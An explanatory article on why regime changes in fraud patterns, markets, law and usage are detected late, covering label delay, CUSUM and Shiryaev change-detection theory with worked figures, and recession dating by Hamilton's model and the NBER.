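# Late detection of regime changes in markets, regulation and usage, and how AI systems change their operating rules

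## What a regime change is and why noticing one takes time

An AI system works under rules that people set for one state of the world, such as a score above which it blocks a payment, a spending cap or an instruction about which law applies. When the market turns, the law changes or people start using the system for something else, those rules stay in force until somebody notices and replaces them, which can take days or many months. In card-fraud detection, for example, noticing takes time because customers and criminals both keep changing their behaviour and the bank finds out only later which payments were fraudulent.

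Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a system modelled on the one that the payments company Worldline runs. The system first runs ordinary checks on a payment request, such as the PIN and the balance. It then applies blocking rules, which are if-then statements that investigators write by hand to refuse certain payments outright. The real rules are secret, so the paper gives a realistic substitute that refuses internet purchases on unsecured websites. The bank authorises the payments that pass and then scores them for risk. Part of the score comes from more hand-written rules, one of which might give a fraud score of 0.95 to a card used on two continents within an hour. The rest comes from a statistical model trained on past payments. Investigators telephone the cardholders in the riskiest cases and can check perhaps 100 cards a day. About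 0.2% of all payments are fraudulent.

The blocking rules, the scoring rules, the cut-off for an alert and the limit of 100 cards are all *operating rules*, meaning the decision thresholds, limits, instructions, policies and fallback procedures that govern what a deployed system may do. They suit a particular *regime*, a period in which the process that produces the system's inputs and outcomes stays roughly the same. A *regime change* is a lasting change in that process, such as criminals permanently adopting a new method of fraud. In its first week, this can look like the December shopping rush, which isn't a regime change because spending returns to normal in January.

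Dal Pozzolo's team compared a fraud-detection model trained only once with one that they retrained every day on outcomes 15 days old. In payments by European cardholders from the autumn and winter of 2013–14, the first model's 100 daily alerts contained 20 defrauded cards on average, and the retrained model's contained 24. In a longer dataset from 2014–15, the averages were 23 and 24. Conditions had therefore changed, though not dramatically, and the comparison cannot show what the changes were.

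### Two ways the data can change

Let X stand for everything the system can see about a payment (amount, shop, country, time since the last purchase) and Y for the fact it wants to know, fraud or no fraud. The joint distribution of the two, meaning how often each combination occurs, splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X)

P(X) describes which payments come in. P(Y|X) is the probability that a payment with given features is fraudulent. An *input shift* changes P(X) but not P(Y|X). For example, customers may start shopping abroad more, while a given kind of foreign purchase is no more likely to be fraudulent than before. A *concept shift* changes P(Y|X), so the correct answer for the same input changes. Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues, who worked with the Luxembourg bank BGL BNP Paribas, give a banking example of each in *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution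 Drifts*. Opening a system to a new type of client can shift the inputs, and a change in the economic context can shift the concept. Often both shifts happen together.

European payment statistics offer a plausible case of concept shift. EBA (2025), the European Union's banking authority, reported jointly with the European Central Bank that strong customer authentication (checking identity with two independent proofs, such as a password and a phone) still works against the kinds of fraud it was designed for. But criminals increasingly manipulate the payer into sending the money. A correctly authenticated transfer used to be good evidence that the payment was legitimate, but it is weaker evidence when the genuine customer is being deceived. Total losses rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, although the fraud rate stayed at around 0.002% of the value of payments. The change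 is uneven across payment types. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025) notes that manipulation dominates fraud in credit transfers, while in most card fraud the criminal still issues the payment order, typically with stolen details.

Terminology varies between authors. Many call input shift "covariate shift". "Concept drift" can mean either concept shift alone or any change at all, and Dal Pozzolo and colleagues use it for changes in both customers and fraudsters. *Drift* by itself is a convenient word for any change over time in the data a deployed model receives.

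It helps to separate the two factors because changes in them become visible at different times. A bank can watch P(X) as payments arrive, but it can check P(Y|X) only after it learns which payments were fraudulent. *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels* (Sethi, Gupta and colleagues at Mastercard, 2025) calls the interval before these outcomes arrive a "blind period". In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) inserted artificial changes into a public set of about 590,000 transactions and monitored it without outcomes. The monitor caught the input shifts in every test window but missed concept shift whenever P(X) stayed constant, because nothing it measured had changed. Fraudsters have a strong incentive to cause this kind of change by making their payments resemble honest ones.

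### Four waits

The time from a regime change to a working new rule has four parts: the wait for evidence, for that evidence to become statistically convincing, for a decision, and for the new rule to take effect.

The wait for evidence is mostly *label delay*, the time between a model's output and the outcome that shows whether it was right. Cardholders dispute a payment only once they read their statements, and the bank treats an undisputed payment as genuine only after some weeks. Sethi and colleagues put the delay for fraud at one to six months. For consumer loans, *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives 12 to 36 months. The investigators' phone calls bring answers sooner, but only about cards that the current model already scores as suspicious. If a new type of fraud gets low scores, the investigators never see it, and the early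 evidence looks fine. The true relation may also have drifted again by the time the outcomes are in, a problem *Mind the Gap* describes for systems that predict nonpayment at Meta.

The evidence then has to stand out from chance. In the 2013–14 card data, the number of defrauded cards among the 100 alerts had a standard deviation of about 12 from day to day, while the untouched model's average loss was 4. If each day were independent of the one before, the bank would need to average about five weeks of results before a lasting loss of 4 cards reached twice the standard error. But the number of defrauded cards tends to run high or low for weeks at a time, so the real wait would be longer. A more sensitive detector shortens the wait but produces more *false alarms*, which are alarms raised when nothing has changed. Statisticians worked out the exact trade-off between 1954 and 1986. The *detection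 delay*, the time between the change and the alarm, is the wait for evidence plus the wait for that evidence to stand out from chance.

After an alarm, somebody still has to investigate, settle on a cause and approve a response before anything changes. Macovei (2026), in *Why fraud prevention cannot remain reactive in 2026*, describes a cycle at European banks in which criminals find a gap, the bank notices losses, analysts investigate, and the bank adds a new rule to its engine. Macovei argues that fraud teams are losing ground more because of the queue of cases waiting for an analyst than because of the quality of the model. This is a trade editor's judgement rather than a measurement, but it is consistent with the 100-card limit.

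The last wait is for the approved change to reach the live system. Simonetto and colleagues report that at BGL BNP Paribas, labels typically take 10 days to arrive and a new model takes 28 days to deploy, because the bank requires quality assurance and manual validation. The change would therefore be 38 days late even with a perfect detector and an instant decision. Some of the 28 days is decision time, since validation can still stop the new model, and the boundary between deciding and deploying is blurred in most organisations. Some operating rules can change faster. In the Worldline-style system, investigators can add a blocking rule by hand, and the model retrains at the end of each day.

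Worldline's *Fraud at the Speed of Payments* now advertises a product that automatically extracts new fraud patterns, turns them into rules and puts them into production, including at night and on weekends. If it works as the company describes, it would remove most of the last two waits. It would also remove the analyst who might have checked whether the pattern was real, so mistakes in the alarm would reach customers faster.

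### Markets, laws and usage

These waits fall differently on the three sources of change.

Nobody announces the start of a new market regime, so people infer it afterwards from prices, which also fluctuate for no lasting reason. *Domain Specific Concept Drift Detectors for Predicting Financial Time Series* (Neri, 2021) treats the phases of a market as concept drifts that a detector has to find in the price series. A trading system that forecasts tomorrow's price learns tomorrow whether it was right, but it takes longer to tell whether the regime has changed, because a bad week at the start of a new regime looks much like a bad week in the old one.

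A law usually has a published date. The European Union's Instant Payments Regulation entered into force in April 2024 and, as Macovei recounts, obliged payment providers to be able to receive instant payments from 9 January 2025. A bank had about nine months to prepare and did not need a statistical test to detect the change. In terms of the factorisation, a new law is often a concept shift, because the permitted answer to the same request changes on that date. A monitor that checks only the inputs would miss this. The hard part is updating the system, because somebody must identify every threshold and instruction that depends on the old law, rewrite and test them, and switch them over on the right day. If the system still applies the old law a month later, the organisation has failed to maintain it, and a better detector would not have helped.

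The indirect effects of a law have no such date. Instant payments leave fraud teams less time to stop a transfer, but there is no published date for when criminals will begin to exploit that. A legal date can sometimes help explain a change in a market, though most market data come without one. Drift researchers often test their methods on a set of 45,312 half-hourly records from an electricity market. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) lists this dataset as having a documented abrupt regime change. The change can be documented because an expansion of the market's rules in 1996 caused it.

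Usage tends to change gradually, as new people arrive and existing users try new purposes. A monitor that compares this week with last week may therefore miss a change that is large over a year. A current example is shopping by AI agents, programs that browse and pay on a customer's behalf. In September 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams, fraud* (Revell, 2026) reported a group of banks' warning that such agents risked outpacing consumer protections and industry standards. In October, JPMorgan Chase said it was blocking outside agents from logging in to customer accounts or acting on them, according to *‘You don’t want rogue agents'* (Hong, 2026). By 13 November, the bank was also blocking agents that shop with a card number the customer has given them, according to *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (PYMNTS, 2026), which draws on the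 Wall Street Journal.

JPMorgan's new operating rule has a date, but it would be hard to name the day the usage regime changed. Agents were already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup by then. Institutions can face the same change in usage, as these banks did, without adopting the same rule.

### From a correct alarm to the right rule

Even when the fraud system correctly detects that payments have changed, the bank doesn't know what to do, because it doesn't know the cause. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) distinguishes three causes. Fraudsters may have adapted to whatever blocked them. Genuine customers may have changed their habits, with the season or in an emergency such as the pandemic. Or the company may have updated an earlier model, such as one that screens people at login. The updated model catches different fraudsters, so the payment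 model receives a different mix.

Each cause calls for a different response. A new attack may need a blocking rule today and a retrained model later. If more customers are travelling, the rule about activity on two continents within an hour may need loosening, or no change may be needed. An update to the login model could call for a new alert threshold or a *rollback* to the earlier version. A statistic that measures how far this month's payments differ from last year's is high in all of these cases, so measuring it more precisely won't show which cause is responsible.

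*Failing Loudly* (2018), an early systematic comparison of shift detectors, observed that distributions shift constantly in practice and that the changes are often benign. A shift does no harm if P(Y|X) stays the same and the new inputs fall where the model's answers were already good. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) documents such a case in fraud data, where the features shifted across successive later periods but a model trained on the first period showed no statistically significant loss of performance. To look for concept shift, the study trained a classifier to tell old transactions from new ones and then gave it the fraud labels as well. The labels should have helped the classifier if P(Y|X) had changed, but they did not.

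*When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (2026) reports the reverse, a severe failure with little visible shift. The performance of a Bitcoin fraud model collapsed partway through the test period, while the measured distance between old and new inputs stayed modest and correlated only weakly with performance. The change was in the share of illicit transactions, which fell from about 14% to under 2%. If illicit transactions still look the same, a suspicious-looking transaction is now much less likely to be illicit, so P(Y|X) has changed although P(X) has barely moved. Even if the model wrongly flags the same share of honest transactions as before, its false alerts then far outnumber the few true ones. A bank that ranked its alarms by the size of the input shift would have given this one low priority.

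Some researchers therefore consider only harmful shifts worth an alarm. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of models pre-trained to make predictions from tables of data, calls a shift harmful if accuracy falls by more than sampling noise could explain, about 4.8 percentage points with 1,280 examples. It counts an alarm on any other shift in the data as false. This standard is stricter than the usual one and suits a bank that must spend 28 days on every new model. Applying it requires knowing the accuracy, which in live fraud detection means waiting for the outcomes.

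## 1954–1986: how fast a change can be detected

Once outcomes arrive, there is a limit to how quickly anyone can detect a regime change from them. The statisticians who worked out this limit were mostly thinking about factory inspection.

In the 1920s the American engineer Walter Shewhart introduced the control chart, on which an inspector plots each measurement and raises an alarm when one falls outside fixed limits. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, point out that using only the latest measurement keeps the method simple but can make it unacceptably slow to detect small changes. If a machine starts cutting parts slightly too wide, each part may look normal on its own, even though the last two hundred taken together would reveal the fault.

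### Page's running sum

In 1954 Ewan Page of the University of Cambridge published the CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which adds up past evidence.

Suppose a bank checks 200 randomly chosen fraud-model decisions every day and learns at once which were wrong. Normally 5% are wrong. The bank wants an alarm if the error rate rises to 8% and stays there.

For each checked decision x, CUSUM compares the probability of that outcome under the new regime, f1(x), with its probability under the old one, f0(x). The logarithm of their ratio is the *log-likelihood ratio*. An error is more typical of the new regime and scores ln(0.08/0.05) = +0.4700. A correct decision is slightly more typical of the old regime and scores ln(0.92/0.95) = −0.0321. The sum starts at S_0 = 0, and every outcome updates it:

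S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + ln(f1(x_t)/f0(x_t)))

The alarm goes off the first time S_t reaches a threshold h.

After two correct decisions the sum is still 0, because the maximum stops it from going negative. An error then raises it to 0.470, six correct decisions lower it to 0.277, and another error raises it to 0.747. One error raises the sum by as much as 14 to 15 correct decisions lower it. The sum therefore keeps falling back to zero at the old rate of one error in 20 decisions, but drifts upwards at the new rate of one in 12.5.

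Without the floor at zero, a year of normal operation would leave the sum near −510, and the new regime would need about ten months just to bring it back to zero. The floor makes S_t equal to the largest log-likelihood ratio over all possible starting dates of the change, so the bank can test every date at once while storing a single number.

Page judged such charts by their *average run length*, the mean number of observations before an alarm. Most later authors reserve the term for the case where nothing has changed and the alarm is false. If the bank tolerates an average run length of 100,000 outcomes, it accepts an average of one false alarm in 500 days, but the chance of a false alarm within the first 90 days is still about one in six. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, note that a guarantee on average run length allows a false alarm to occur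 eventually with probability one, unlike newer tests that limit the chance of ever raising one.

### What "fastest" means

A fair comparison of detectors must hold the false alarm rate fixed and find which detector has the shortest delay. But the delay depends on when the change occurs and on the sum's value at that moment. The main theories handle this differently.

Andrei Kolmogorov brought Albert Shiryaev into work on the problem at the Steklov Institute in Moscow. Shiryaev published *The problem of quickest detection of a violation of stationary behavior* in 1961 and developed optimal methods in *On Optimum Methods in Quickest Detection Problems* (1963). In the standard version of this theory, the change comes at a random time, with a known probability ρ of arriving at any given step. After each outcome, the observer computes the probability p that the change has already happened. First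 p rises to p + (1 − p)ρ, because the change may have come since the last outcome. Then the odds, p/(1 − p), are multiplied by f1(x)/f0(x). In the fraud example, an error raises the odds by 60%, and a correct decision lowers them by about 3%.

Shiryaev's rule raises the alarm when p reaches a fixed level. With a level of 0.99, there is at most a 1% chance that the alarm comes before the change. Among all rules with the same probability of a false alarm, this one has the smallest average delay. But the rule depends on ρ, and a bank that has been through two or three regime changes has very little basis for estimating how often they come.

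Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, removed the need for ρ by treating the date of the change as fixed but unknown. Lorden required an average run length of at least some chosen number, and scored a detector by its largest average delay across every possible date of the change and every possible sequence of observations before it. The best detector minimises this score. According to Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, much of Lorden's early work on such problems grew out of collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

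CUSUM takes longest on average to detect a change that occurs when the sum is zero, because any positive sum is already closer to h. Its score is therefore the average time the sum takes to climb from 0 to h under the new regime. Lorden proved that CUSUM is *asymptotically* optimal, meaning that the ratio of its score to the best possible score approaches 1 as false alarms become ever rarer.

Moustakides (1986) proved in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* that Page's CUSUM rule is exactly optimal under Lorden's criterion for any required average run length. This includes a bank's requirement of 100,000, which the earlier limiting result could not settle. Page had designed the chart for practical use without deriving it from any such criterion, and the proof came 32 years later.

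Lorden's worst case is arguably too pessimistic, because it assumes that the change arrives at the least convenient moment. In 1985 Moshe Pollak proposed a milder criterion, which still takes the worst date but averages over the observations before it. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe later work by Moustakides in which Lorden's criterion corresponds to an adversary who sees the observations and times the change accordingly, and Pollak's to one who doesn't see them. Fraudsters who can track what happens to their test payments are somewhere between the two.

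The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure is better than CUSUM under at least one reasonable criterion. It adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible starting dates, while CUSUM keeps only the largest. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) explains that this procedure has the smallest average delay when the change comes after the detector has been running for a long time. That may describe a deployed model better than Lorden's worst case does. When false alarms are rare, though, the two procedures' delays differ by only a small percentage, and a simple formula approximates both.

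### The delay formula

Under the old regime, the likelihood ratio f1(x)/f0(x) averages exactly 1, so a running product of such ratios behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. The chance that it ever grows e^h-fold is at most e^−h. CUSUM in effect starts a new game at every outcome, so false alarms should occur at most about once in e^h outcomes. Setting h to the logarithm of the required average run length is therefore enough to limit false alarms.

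Now suppose the change has happened. The sum rises at each outcome by an average of

D(f1‖f0) = Σ f1(x) ln(f1(x)/f0(x))

This is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* of the new distribution from the old, a measure of how easy the two are to tell apart. By a result known as Wald's identity, the average height that such a sum has reached when it stops equals the average step multiplied by the average number of steps. Climbing to h therefore takes about h/D outcomes. Putting the two halves together gives

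detection delay ≈ ln(average run length) / D(f1‖f0)

For a rise from 5% to 8%, D is 0.08 × 0.4700 − 0.92 × 0.0321, or about 0.0081. The logarithm of 100,000 is 11.51, so the formula gives a delay of about 1,425 outcomes, or seven days at 200 outcomes a day. For a rise to 20%, D is 0.140 and the delay is about 82 outcomes, or less than half a day.

These figures are too high for the best detector. The argument about false alarms counted a separate game for each outcome, but games that start close together often win together. If the sum that started on Monday morning reaches h, so do many of those that started a little earlier or later, and they all produce the same alarm. In the fraud example, the true average run length is about 170 times e^h. A bank that sets h to 11.51 would get one false alarm in roughly 17 million outcomes, or more than two centuries, but would take longer than necessary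 to detect a change. To get one in 100,000, it can set h to about 6.4, which gives an average delay of about 690 outcomes, or 3.4 days.

| Lasting new error rate | KL divergence from 5% | Delay by the formula | Delay of the best-tuned CUSUM | Extra errors before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.00099 | 11,600 outcomes | 3,640 outcomes (18 days) | 36 |
| 8% | 0.0081 | 1,425 outcomes | 690 outcomes (3.4 days) | 21 |
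| 20% | 0.140 | 82 outcomes | 59 outcomes (0.3 days) | 9 |

Moustakides proved that no detector with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case delay than the tuned CUSUM. A bank whose error rate rises from 5% to 6% should therefore expect to wait two to three weeks for an alarm, even with the best software. The divergence shrinks roughly with the square of the change, so even the best possible detector finds a small lasting change late. As the last column shows, a small change also does more total damage before the alarm than a large one. That column counts only the decisions the bank happened to check.

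CUSUM is still clearly better than looking at each day separately. If the bank raised an alarm whenever a day's 200 checks contained 20 or more errors, it would get a false alarm about every 375 days and take 5.6 days on average to notice the rise to 8%. With a limit of 21 errors, those figures would be about 860 days and 8.2 days. CUSUM takes 3.4 days, with a false-alarm rate between those two.

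All these delays are averages, and single cases vary widely. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates CUSUM with a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, too small to see in a plot of the data. With a threshold of 2, the alarm came 60 observations after the change, compared with an average delay of about 250 at this threshold. A threshold of 1 would have been faster, but on the same data it gave a false alarm at observation 112, before the change at 500.

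### What tolerance for false alarms buys

Because the formula uses the logarithm of the run length, accepting many more false alarms shortens the detection delay only slightly. If the bank tolerates ten times as many, or one every 50 days, the delay falls by ln(10)/0.0081, or about 285 outcomes. The more exact calculation gives about 276. By either calculation, the bank detects the change at most a day and a half sooner.

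Because of the same logarithm, a large cut in false alarms adds relatively little delay. Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated Shiryaev's rule on a shift of one standard deviation. Cutting the probability of a false alarm a hundredfold, from about 5.6 in 10,000 to 5.6 in a million, lengthened the average delay only from 18.6 to 27.6 observations. Where each alarm sets off an expensive investigation, waiting for nine more observations may be worthwhile. The same reduction adds far more delay when the shift is small.

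Checking more decisions shortens the delay more than tolerating more false alarms does. If the bank checks 400 a day and still allows one false alarm in 500 days, the delay in detecting the rise to 8% falls from 3.4 days to about 1.9. The bank could also skip some checks. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe a version of Shiryaev's rule that skips observations while the probability of a change is low. With normally distributed data and a moderate false-alarm probability, this version cut the observations needed before the change by more than half and kept the delay within 10% of the original rule's.

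### When the assumptions fail

The optimality proof makes three assumptions that do not hold for a deployed fraud model: the observer knows both distributions exactly, outcomes are independent given the date of the change, and each outcome is available immediately.

The new distribution is the hardest to know in advance. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, warn that CUSUM loses its optimality when the true distributions differ from the assumed ones. If the bank has tuned its chart for an error rate of 8% and the rate rises to 20%, the alarm takes about 94 outcomes instead of the 59 needed by a chart tuned for 20%, a negligible difference. The delay is more serious when the change is smaller than the chart was tuned for. With the scores for 8%, the sum drifts upwards only if the error rate exceeds 6.4%. At 6% it still tends to fall, so only a chance cluster of errors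 can trigger the alarm. This takes about 5,700 outcomes on average, or four weeks, compared with 18 days for a chart tuned for 6%.

Lorden's 1971 paper already contained a partial remedy, which statisticians now call the generalised likelihood ratio. At every step, the observer tries all starting dates with a range of possible new error rates and keeps the combination that best fits the data. For a broad class of distributions, the delay approaches ln(average run length)/D whatever the new rate is, as if the observer had known it. But this guarantee again holds only in the limit of very rare false alarms. The method also has no simple update like Page's, so it has to go back over past data at every step. Some alternatives reduce the computation by using only a recent window of data or, as Wang and Xie describe, by running several CUSUM charts side by side, each tuned to a different change.

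Mistakes about the old regime mainly cause false alarms. Suppose the model's normal error rate was 6% all along, and the bank had estimated 5% from too small a sample. The chart tuned for 8% then raises a false alarm about every 5,700 outcomes, or every four weeks, instead of every 500 days as the bank had planned. If the bank corrects the baseline to 6% and resets the threshold, it gets a false alarm only every 500 days again. But the rise to 8% is now a smaller change, and detecting it takes about 1,460 outcomes, twice as long as before. Mei (2006), in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*, instead fixed the detection delay that the user requires and then minimised the frequency of false alarms.

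Dependence between outcomes has a similar effect. A single stolen batch of card numbers, for example, can produce many related errors. In an extreme case where every outcome arrives twice, a CUSUM that treats the copies as independent counts the evidence twice, and its average run length falls from 100,000 outcomes to about 7,000, or five weeks. If the bank recognises the copies and corrects for them, it restores the run length, but 200 outcomes carry only as much information as 100 independent ones. The delay in detecting the rise to 8% becomes about 1,200 outcomes, or six days.

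Dependence in real data is less regular. Veeravalli and Banerjee present an extension by Tze Leung Lai that takes earlier outcomes into account when scoring each new one. The delay formula keeps its form, with the average growth of the new sum replacing D. To use the extension, the bank needs a model of how errors cluster under both regimes, and most organisations don't know their own data well enough to build one.

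Late outcomes add directly to the detection delay. If every outcome takes 30 days to arrive, the alarm for the rise to 8% comes on average 33.4 days after the change, and better tuning of the chart can reduce only the other 3.4 days.

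## 1976–2010: economic regimes and turning points recognised late

People change their behaviour when a government changes its policy, unlike a machine that cuts parts, which behaves the same whatever the inspector decides. In the 1970s these changes in behaviour became a serious problem for economists, who were using statistical models to predict the effects of each policy.

### When a new rule changes the regime

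Economists compared policies using models made up of equations, estimated from past data, that linked quantities such as taxes and investment. They put each policy into the model and left the equations unchanged. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that such comparisons were worthless, however well the model had forecast until then. The equations summarise decisions people made while expecting a particular policy. Under a different policy, people expect something else and decide differently, so the equations change too. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

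One of Lucas's examples concerns a tax credit for firms that buy machines. Suppose a machine costs 100 and loses 15% of its value a year, and the firm's capital costs 14% a year. Using the machine for a year then costs the firm 14 for capital and 15 for wear, or 29 in total. If the government introduces a 10% credit that everyone expects to be permanent, the firm pays only 90, but the machine's resale value also falls by 10% because next year's buyers will get the credit too. A year's use now costs 26.1, which is 2.9 less than before.

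Suppose instead that the credit lasts only one year at a time, with an average gap of five years. In a credit year the firm pays 90 for a machine, plus 12.6 for the capital, and a year later owns a machine worth the full 85, so the year's use costs 17.6. In a year without the credit, it costs 30.7, because the credit may return the next year and lower the resale value. The credit now saves 13.1, about 4.5 times as much as before. An economist who estimated firms' response to permanent credits would badly underestimate their response to a temporary one. Lucas expected the true ratio to be somewhat smaller, since firms take more than a year to adjust.

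The more controversial application was to inflation. Forecasting models in the 1970s implied that a government could keep unemployment lower by accepting permanently higher inflation. In Lucas's account, firms produce more only when prices rise faster than they expected. As long as average inflation stays the same, the data show a stable link between inflation and output. If the government then raises inflation permanently, expectations catch up and the extra output disappears.

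In both examples, the policymaker causes a concept shift by changing the rule. A bank makes the same mistake if it uses last year's payments to estimate how much fraud a new €500 limit would stop. The estimate will be too high, because criminals will learn to ask for €490.

How quickly such a shift arrives depends partly on whether the policymaker announces the new policy. Lucas thought economists had some hope of predicting the response to a rule that the government had announced and explained. People discover an unannounced change only gradually, and nobody can predict how they will behave in the meantime. Keynesian economists disputed how much this mattered in practice. They tested for such changes in behaviour and mostly attributed the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s to other causes.

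### Hamilton's hidden regimes

The Lucas critique gives a reason to expect regime changes but no way to date them. The economist James Hamilton provided a way to do so with the *Markov-switching model*. In this model, the economy is always in one of a few regimes, which nobody observes directly. The chance of switching to another regime next quarter depends only on the current regime, not on how long it has lasted.

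Hamilton (1989), in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, applied a model of this kind to the postwar growth of US gross national product (GNP). He estimated that the economy switched repeatedly between positive and negative growth, and that a typical recession was associated with a permanent 3% drop in the level of output. Later researchers could not reproduce this result for the same years using gross domestic product (GDP) instead of GNP, and the estimates varied with the period they chose.

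Since 2005 Hamilton has published a live version based on GDP, which he describes in *The Econbrowser Recession Indicator Index*. Under its current settings, growth averages 3.9% a year in an expansion and −1.5% in a recession, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points in both. An expansion has a 94.4% probability of continuing into the next quarter, and a recession has a 69.6% probability.

The *filter* is the procedure that updates the probability of recession, p, after each new GDP figure. It has two steps. The first allows for a switch since the last quarter:

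p becomes 0.696p + 0.056(1 − p)

The second multiplies the odds of recession by the likelihood ratio of recession to expansion for the new growth figure y. With these settings the ratio is

exp(0.626 − 0.530y)

Shiryaev's rule from 1961 works in the same way, except that there the change is permanent, whereas here the economy can also switch back.

After a long run of 3% growth, p settles at about 3%. Suppose growth then drops to −1.5%, the recession average, and stays there. The first step raises p from 3% to about 8%, or odds of 0.082. The likelihood ratio is 4.14, so the odds rise to 0.34 and p to 25%, which means expansion still looks three times as likely as recession.

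| Quarter | Growth | p before the figure | p after the figure | p for that quarter, seen from quarter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5% | 8% | 25% | 64% |
| 2 | −1.5% | 22% | 54% | 76% |
| 3 | −1.5% | 40% | 73% | 73% |

One bad quarter usually isn't enough to identify a recession, because recessions are rare and growth rates in recessions and expansions overlap. Hamilton counted 45 recession quarters between 1947 and 2004. GDP grew in 19 of them, and it shrank in 10 expansion quarters. If growth had returned to 3% in the second quarter, the estimated probability of recession, p, would have fallen back to about 10%. A single quarter can raise p from 3% to above 50% only if growth is below about −3.5%.

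In the delay formula, the KL divergence between these two regimes is about 1.43 per quarter, compared with 0.0081 per checked payment for the bank whose error rate rises from 5% to 8%. A quarter's GDP figure therefore provides about as much evidence as 177 checked payments, but the economist waits three months for it, while the bank collects that much evidence in a day.

### Why past regimes look so clear

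The 25% in the first row of the table is a *filtered probability*, which uses only the figures available at the time. The 64% beside it is a *smoothed probability*, which adds the two later figures but leaves the first-quarter data unchanged. Together, the two later figures are 5.15 times as probable if the first quarter was a recession as if it was an expansion. Multiplying the filtered odds of 0.34 by 5.15 gives odds of 1.74, or a probability of 64%.

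Charts of past regimes usually show smoothed probabilities, which draw on later data, so the regimes look far clearer than they did in any live signal. Economists also usually estimate the regimes' averages and switching probabilities from the whole period, including the years after each turning point. Testing a trading system on smoothed regime labels therefore gives it information that was not available at the time.

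The economist Jeremy Piger published monthly recession probabilities in real time through the financial crisis, based on industrial production, income, sales and employment. *Calling recessions in real time*, a post on Hamilton's blog Econbrowser, shows how unstable they were. The filtered probability reached 99.2% with the data for September 2008. With the October data it fell to 16.1%, because production and income had grown that month, although the economy was in the middle of a recession. The smoothed probabilities for the preceding three months all stayed above 80%, enough to declare a recession under the rule that Piger had designed with Marcelle Chauvet. The declaration would have come on 1 January 2009, for a recession that had started in February 2008.

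Statistical agencies also revise their figures. Hamilton (2010), in *Calling Recessions in Real Time*, compares two versions of US GDP for 2001. The version from the end of 2002 shows three successive quarters of decline, a clear recession. The version available on 30 January 2002 gave a much weaker signal, although the recession was already over. After further revisions, the data that the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) now uses do not show even two consecutive quarters of falling GDP during the 2001 recession.

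### How late the official dates come

A committee of economists at the NBER, a private research organisation, sets the dates that almost everyone accepts for US recessions. A *peak* is the month when activity is highest before a recession, and a *trough* is the month when it is lowest. The table compares the committee's announcements, from NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*, with the live calls from Hamilton's index.

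| Turning point | NBER announcement | NBER's lag | Call from Hamilton's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak, December 2007 | 1 December 2008 | 12 months | 30 January 2009 |
| Trough, June 2009 | 20 September 2010 | 15 months | 30 April 2010 |
| Peak, February 2020 | 8 June 2020 | 4 months | 30 July 2020 |
| Trough, April 2020 | 19 July 2021 | 15 months | 28 January 2021 |

For the twelve turning points since 1980, the NBER's Business Cycle Dating Committee took an average of about 7 months to announce a peak and 15 to announce a trough. The longest wait was 21 months, for the trough of March 1991. Troughs are harder to date partly because the indicators turn at different times. The committee dated the 2009 trough to June, although payroll employment kept falling for another eight months.

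NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* describes the committee's approach as retrospective, meaning that it waits until it has enough data to avoid major revisions. The committee has not changed an announced date since it was created in 1978. It made its quickest call in 2020, when the drop in activity was so deep and widespread that it was willing to call it a recession even if it proved brief. This fits the delay formula, in which a large change takes few observations to detect.

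The announcements, though, would be nearly useless as an alarm. The committee announced the start of the 1990 recession in April 1991, a month after it ended. It announced the start of the 2001 recession in that recession's final month, and the start of the 2020 recession two months after it ended. A lender that waited for these announcements to tighten its credit rules would have tightened them just as the recovery began.

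Hamilton's index was slower than the committee at both of the recent peaks and five to six months faster at both troughs. Its dates for the turning points agree with the committee's to within a quarter. Some of its delay is deliberate, because Hamilton reports each quarter's probability only after the next quarter's GDP figure is out, and declares a recession when that probability passes 67%. In the worked example, the probability passes 67% with the third GDP figure, about ten months after the recession began, and the rule then correctly dates the start to the first quarter. The index also uses only GDP, whereas in 2020 the committee could look at monthly employment and weekly unemployment insurance claims.

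Adding such data can also speed up a statistical rule. According to Econbrowser, a model by Chauvet and Hamilton with four monthly indicators would have signalled in August 2008 that a recession had begun the previous December, four months before the committee did. A European model that takes in each new statistic on the day of its release would have raised the probability of a euro-area recession from 3.8% to 98.1% between 24 June and 24 July 2008. Both results were reconstructed afterwards from the data as published at the time, and researchers can discard a model that fails such a test without publishing it. The four calls in the table are better evidence because they were made at the time, though four is a small sample.

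Live use also revealed a weakness that the reconstructions could not. The model has two regimes and must assign every observation to one of them, even an observation that fits neither. GDP in the second quarter of 2020 was so far outside the earlier data that it severely distorted the estimates of both regimes. Hamilton considered adding a third regime for that one quarter, but instead stopped re-estimating the model's settings.

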